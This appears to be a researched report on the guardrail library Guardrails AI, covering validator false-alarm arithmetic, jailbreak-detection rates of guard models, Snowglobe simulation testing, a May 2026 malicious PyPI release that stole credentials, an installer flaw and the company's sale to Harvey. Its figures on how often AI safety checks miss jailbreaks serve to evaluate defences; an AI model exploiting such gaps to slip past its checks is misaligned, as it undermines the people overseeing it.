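Even a validator with good scores can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are bad and a validator has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Of 10,000 outputs, 100 are bad, and the validator catches 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 good outputs, which is 495 false alarms. Only 80 of the 575 flagged outputs, or 14%, are bad.

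If half of the 10,000 outputs were bad, as in the index's jailbreak test, the same validator would catch 4,000 and raise 250 false alarms. Its precision would be 94% and its F1 about 0.86. When only 1% of outputs are bad, its F1 falls to 0.24. A team that chooses a guardrail by its F1 on balanced data may therefore block more good answers than it expects. At its implied rates, Detect Jailbreak would catch 82 attacks and raise almost 1,900 false alarms in 10,000 messages if one in every 100 were an attack.

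Those false alarms do little harm when the on-fail action is noop, but an exception can keep hundreds of acceptable answers from reaching users, and reask can add hundreds of unnecessary model calls.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. In *GuardrailAgent*, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts but detected only 54% of jailbreaks collected from real use. The paper's own system detected 87.5% and wrongly flagged 1.6%. In *AgentTrust*, a list of 50 hand-written patterns raised no false alarms but missed 88.4% of the actions it should have blocked.

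False alarms become much more common when harmless text sounds dangerous. *Exstill* (2026) compared its own guard models with other companies', but not Guardrails AI's, on a thousand harmless questions chosen to sound toxic. Its two models flagged 7.2% and 14.9% of the questions, versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 72.7% and 82.2%, and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.5%. Ordinary users of a medical or legal application could ask many such questions, so its developers would need to test a validator on their own users' messages.

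### Several checks at once

Most developers want more than one check, and the false alarms add up. Suppose a guard runs five independent validators, each of which wrongly flags 2% of good outputs. A good output passes all five with a probability of 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, so together they flag about 9.6% of good outputs. Real validators may make some of the same mistakes, so the total could range from 2%, if all five flag the same good outputs, to 10%, if no two flag the same one.

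Requiring two validators to agree reduces false positives but misses more bad outputs. If two independent checks for the same problem each have 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate, both will flag 0.04% of good outputs and 64% of bad ones. In her talk, Rajpal described another combination, in which a fast, simple check handles the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a slower, better model. This saves time, but a bad output that the fast check confidently approves never reaches the slower model.

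Delay depends on whether the checks run at the same time or one after another. In the test on security logs, NeMo raised the median response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds because an accepted input went through three LLM calls in a row. A blocked input stopped after one call, at about half a second, so harmless requests waited longest. When a guard runs its validators in parallel, the wait is roughly that of the slowest one. Adding ProvenanceLLM to a guard that already checks for PII on a GPU would still raise the wait from 0.07 to about 4.3 seconds, by the index's figures.

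## Customers, security incidents and the market for guardrail software

The Guardrails library had about 10,000 downloads a month in February 2024 and, according to Harvey, more than 250,000 a month by September 2026. Harvey gave that figure while announcing its purchase of the company, so it had a reason to pick a flattering one, but an outside count roughly agrees. Depscope, a site that rates software packages, lists 54,486 downloads a week for *guardrails-ai* around May 2026, or about 235,000 a month.

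Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a library. Many companies test their software automatically and reinstall every package for each test. A team that does this 20 times a day for 22 working days adds 440 downloads a month, so fewer than 600 such teams could account for Harvey's whole figure. The count can also understate use, because a company may install the library once and run it for millions of conversations. Download counts also don't show which validators people ran, or whether they ran any in a finished product.

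GitHub stars, which users click to bookmark a project, grew more slowly. Ecosyste.ms counted 6,112 in December 2025, and the software site dev.co listed about 7,100 in July 2026. The library is free, so its stars and downloads bring in no money. The company's paid products were Snowglobe and a managed version of the framework called Guardrails Pro, which Suphi Cankurt's software review *Guardrails AI* (2026) mentions.

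### Snowglobe

A developer who installs Guardrails still has to choose among dozens of validators, and the right choice depends on how the application fails. Guardrails AI built another product, Snowglobe, in response to complaints from users of the open-source library. A member of the Snowglobe team wrote on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, that these users often said it was hard to tell what was working, and that hand-built test sets had never given them enough confidence to release an application. Snowglobe launched on Product Hunt on 14 August 2025, according to hunted.space, which tracks launches on the site.

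The developer connects a chatbot to Snowglobe, then sets the personas, the scenarios and the number of conversations. A persona is a simulated user with a particular way of talking. Snowglobe writes the users' messages, and the chatbot answers as it would answer real people. The conversations run over several turns, so they can reveal failures that a single test question would miss. For example, a chatbot might correctly refuse a refund at first, then grant it when the customer insists that an employee promised one. The developer then gets a report on the patterns of failure and the types of user who ran into them.

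Guardrails AI also sold the conversations as "judge-labeled" test data, which normally means that an LLM has marked each answer as good or bad. Developers could rerun the same tests after every change and compare error rates, according to AI Engineer. They could also use the data to train the chatbot further, for instance on pairs of answers with one marked as better.

Simulating many conversations helps find failures that are too rare to find easily by hand. If a chatbot fails in one conversation in 1,000, a set of 50 handwritten tests has about a 5% chance of triggering the failure at least once. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 simulated conversations and 95% with 3,000. Snowglobe's self-service plan allowed 250 scenarios an hour, so 3,000 would take 12 hours if each scenario were one conversation.

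These odds hold only if simulated users behave like real ones. In the launch post on Product Hunt, a founder compared Snowglobe to the simulators used for self-driving cars and wrote that Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on real roads but more than 20 billion in simulation. A driving simulator can rely on the laws of physics, but no similar laws predict what a frustrated customer will type. If the personas are more polite or articulate than the real customers, even a thousand simulated conversations can miss the same failure. The labels can also be wrong, since a judge that applies a company's refund policy incorrectly will mark wrong answers as right. Snowglobe depends more than the library does on models checking one another, which Rajpal had hoped to avoid.

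Snowglobe customers got $25 of free credit, then paid for what they simulated. Guardrails AI's *Pay for what you simulate* also describes an enterprise plan, which included an engineer dedicated to the customer's application, custom quality measures and guaranteed performance targets for the chatbot. The company would meet those targets by running simulations, analysing the failures and adjusting the customer's model and prompts. It also wrote a report recommending guardrails, so Snowglobe could lead customers back to the library. Much of this plan was consulting work, which a small company can't expand as easily as software.

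### Named customers

The clearest evidence about customers concerns Snowglobe. Guardrails AI quotes Shameek Kundu, executive director of AI Verify, a Singapore government initiative for testing AI, as saying that the initiative's partners used simulation to create thousands of user scenarios based on real-world edge cases. This indicates how much testing they did, but not how many faults they found or whether their applications failed less often afterwards.

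Justin Zhao, who works on safety evaluations at Meta, went further and credited Snowglobe with "dramatically reducing production failures", but he gave no figure. His endorsement also doesn't establish that Meta was a customer. The launch post mentions customers who had generated tens of thousands of conversations and saved weeks of writing test cases by hand. That benefit is plausible, but it is again a measure of effort saved.

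SCB 10X, the Thai investor in the company, contributed a validator to the framework. It also had a school chatbot with 9,000 students in 300 schools, but those figures don't show how well the chatbot's guardrails worked. MasterClass, which sells online courses, and Singapore's Changi Airport were also named as customers, though that alone doesn't show how much they used the product or what they gained from it.

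### The malicious release of May 2026

At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the library, 0.10.1, on PyPI. OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), the maintainers' advisory in a public database of software vulnerabilities, rates the incident 9.6 out of 10 for severity. The attacker had added a few lines of code that downloaded a second program from the attacker's server and ran it whenever a program on a Linux computer loaded the library.

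SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) describes a campaign that compromised more than 170 packages on npm, the main repository for JavaScript, and two on PyPI, one from Guardrails and one from the French AI company Mistral. According to Google's open-source security team in OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), the malicious package steals credentials and uses them to spread to other packages. A library like Guardrails is a useful target for such an attack because it often runs on machines that hold access keys for model providers and cloud services.

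Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, which draws on the project's own advisory, reports that the attacker stole an employee's GitHub access token and used it to run automated jobs in several of the company's repositories. Those jobs exposed the secrets needed to publish on PyPI. SafeDep had noticed earlier that the attacker bypassed the project's normal release process, but did not know where the credentials came from. The two accounts are consistent, since anyone with the publishing secrets could bypass that process.

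Security researchers found the malicious version within about two hours, and PyPI blocked the whole project. SafeDep's report of the block is marked 03:05 UTC on 12 May, two hours and five minutes after the stated time of publication, which supports the company's account. The maintainers told users to return to version 0.10.0, and told anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the machine as compromised and replace every credential on it. The company also cancelled all Snowglobe and Guardrails Hub access keys at 2 p.m. on 13 May, 44 hours after the attack began. A clean version, 0.10.2, followed on 4 June. *CVE-2026-45758* in the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists it as safe.

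The number of people who installed the malicious version is unknown. At the download rate from around that time, users would have downloaded the package about 650 times in an average two hours. Many of those downloads would have been of older releases, so the number of people affected was probably in the hundreds at most. The company reported no sign that data had been stolen through its own systems and no requests to its servers from version 0.10.1. This is reassuring about Snowglobe and the Hub but is little evidence about users' machines, because the malicious code contacted the attacker's server and had no need to contact the company's, so the company's logs would not have shown a theft from a user.

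### The Hub's installer and its closure

A separate flaw became public on 12 May, the day after the attack. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-31233 Detail* (2026), it was in the tool that installed validators from Guardrails Hub, and it affected versions of the library through 0.6.7. Each validator came with a file of instructions that could name a script to run after installation. The installer ran that script without checking it, so anyone able to publish a validator on the Hub could run code on the computer of everyone who installed it.

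OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10, a higher score than the actual attack received. The score reflects how much damage an attacker could do and how easily, but an attacker would first have needed a way to publish on the Hub. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-31233* estimates a 0.63% chance that someone would exploit the flaw in the following 30 days. No one is known to have done so.

The company soon retired the installer. From version 0.11.0, validators are ordinary public packages on PyPI, and developers no longer need an account key to install them. Guardrails AI kept the old commands working for a transition period. This removes the Hub as a place to attack, but developers now depend on PyPI, where the May attack took place, for every validator as well as for the library. However, many outside researchers scan new PyPI packages, which is probably why they caught version 0.10.1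 so quickly. A small private catalogue is unlikely to get the same attention.

The same change ended the company's service for running validators' models on its own servers, which Guardrails AI's *Remote Validation Inference* describes as a free preview. The loss matters most to developers without a GPU, because some of these models take milliseconds on a GPU but tens of seconds on an ordinary processor. That is too slow for a live chat, so these developers have to rent a GPU or choose a simpler validator.

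Both of the company's own guides give 6 August 2026 as the final cutoff, for the Hub's private catalogue and for the servers, so that date is better supported than the 25 August given in some accounts. It is still only a planned date. In late October the guide to remote inference still said that the servers "are being shut down", so it doesn't confirm that the company switched them off on 6 August.

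### The project since the sale

The Hub's catalogue stayed online after its installer stopped working. Guardrails AI's *The Guardrails Hub* still listed 65 validators on 24 November 2026, eleven weeks after the sale. This is weak evidence that Harvey is maintaining the project, because a web page can stay online without anyone looking after it.

Activity in the code repository would be better evidence, but it is hard to date. beam's *guardrails-ai/guardrails*, an undated entry on a site that tracks AI tools, labels the project "stalling", with the last change a month earlier. The entry shows about 7,400 stars, and the project had been gaining roughly 150 a month. That would date the entry to around September and the last change to around August, possibly before the sale. A month without changes also isn't unusual for a library that had just finished a large migration.

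The future of Snowglobe is even less clear. Harvey praised it in September but did not say whether outside customers could keep using it, and no announcement of a shutdown has come to light. Snowglobe's customers depend on Harvey's decision more than the library's users do, because the library's Apache licence would let people keep using it even if Harvey stopped work on the project. Somebody would still have to fix security flaws and keep up with changes in the models.

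### Free competitors and other sales

Developers who want to leave Guardrails have free alternatives from much larger companies. One is NeMo Guardrails, which NVIDIA was still adding to in 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.24.0 let each check return an explicit decision to allow, block or change a message, which is close to what a Guardrails validator and its on-fail action do together. Another is OpenAI's guardrails library for Python and TypeScript. NVIDIA and OpenAI make their money from other products and can afford to give this software away, while Guardrails AI had to find something to sell alongside its free library.

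Guardrails are also becoming a built-in feature of larger platforms. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* explains how customers of its OpenShift AI platform can turn on NVIDIA's toolkit. They can also apply it at the gateway through which agents call outside tools, so one set of rules covers every agent. A customer who already pays for such a platform has less reason to buy a separate product.

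Harvey's purchase was the third of its kind in nine months:

| Company sold | What it made | Buyer and date announced | Buyer's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterbox Labs | Model testing and guardrails | Red Hat, 16 December 2025 | Add both to its AI platform |
| Promptfoo | Tools for finding security problems in AI software | OpenAI, 9 March 2026 | Build them into Frontier, its platform for agents |
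| Guardrails AI | The Guardrails library and Snowglobe | Harvey, 9 September 2026 | Use the team's expertise in its own agents |

The buyers may value what the software does. Red Hat presented Chatterbox Labs' technology as a necessary security layer for AI, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI bought Promptfoo to help large companies reduce the risks of using AI. Harvey has a further reason to want checks that don't depend on one model provider. The Next Web reported that Harvey built one of its products on a Chinese open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, because it was capable enough and cheaper than an American rival. A company that changes models to save money needs its own way to check whether the new one behaves as well as the old one.

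The other reading is that guardrails are hard to sell on their own. All three buyers sell a bigger product that guardrails make easier to trust. The history of LLM Guard, another free guardrail library, fits this view. After the security company Palo Alto Networks bought its maker, Protect AI, development slowed, and in July 2026 the owners archived the code and stopped maintaining it. This account comes from Grepture, a competitor with an interest in winning over LLM Guard's users, though it also calls archiving more honest than leaving a project to decay. Grepture lists similar cases, including Humanloop, a tool for LLM developers that closed after its team joined Anthropic.

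Both readings can be true, because a company can need a function badly and still prefer to get it free or as part of another product. For Guardrails AI, the second reading has more support. The company had one known funding round, its most popular product was free, and its most expensive plan relied on engineers' time. Harvey's chief executive also described his purchases as a way to hire teams. The Hub's closure a month before the sale also supports this reading, although the company may have been preparing for a deal already under discussion. Revenue figures or a sale price could overturn this judgment, but neither is public. OpenAI did not disclose what it paid for Promptfoo either.
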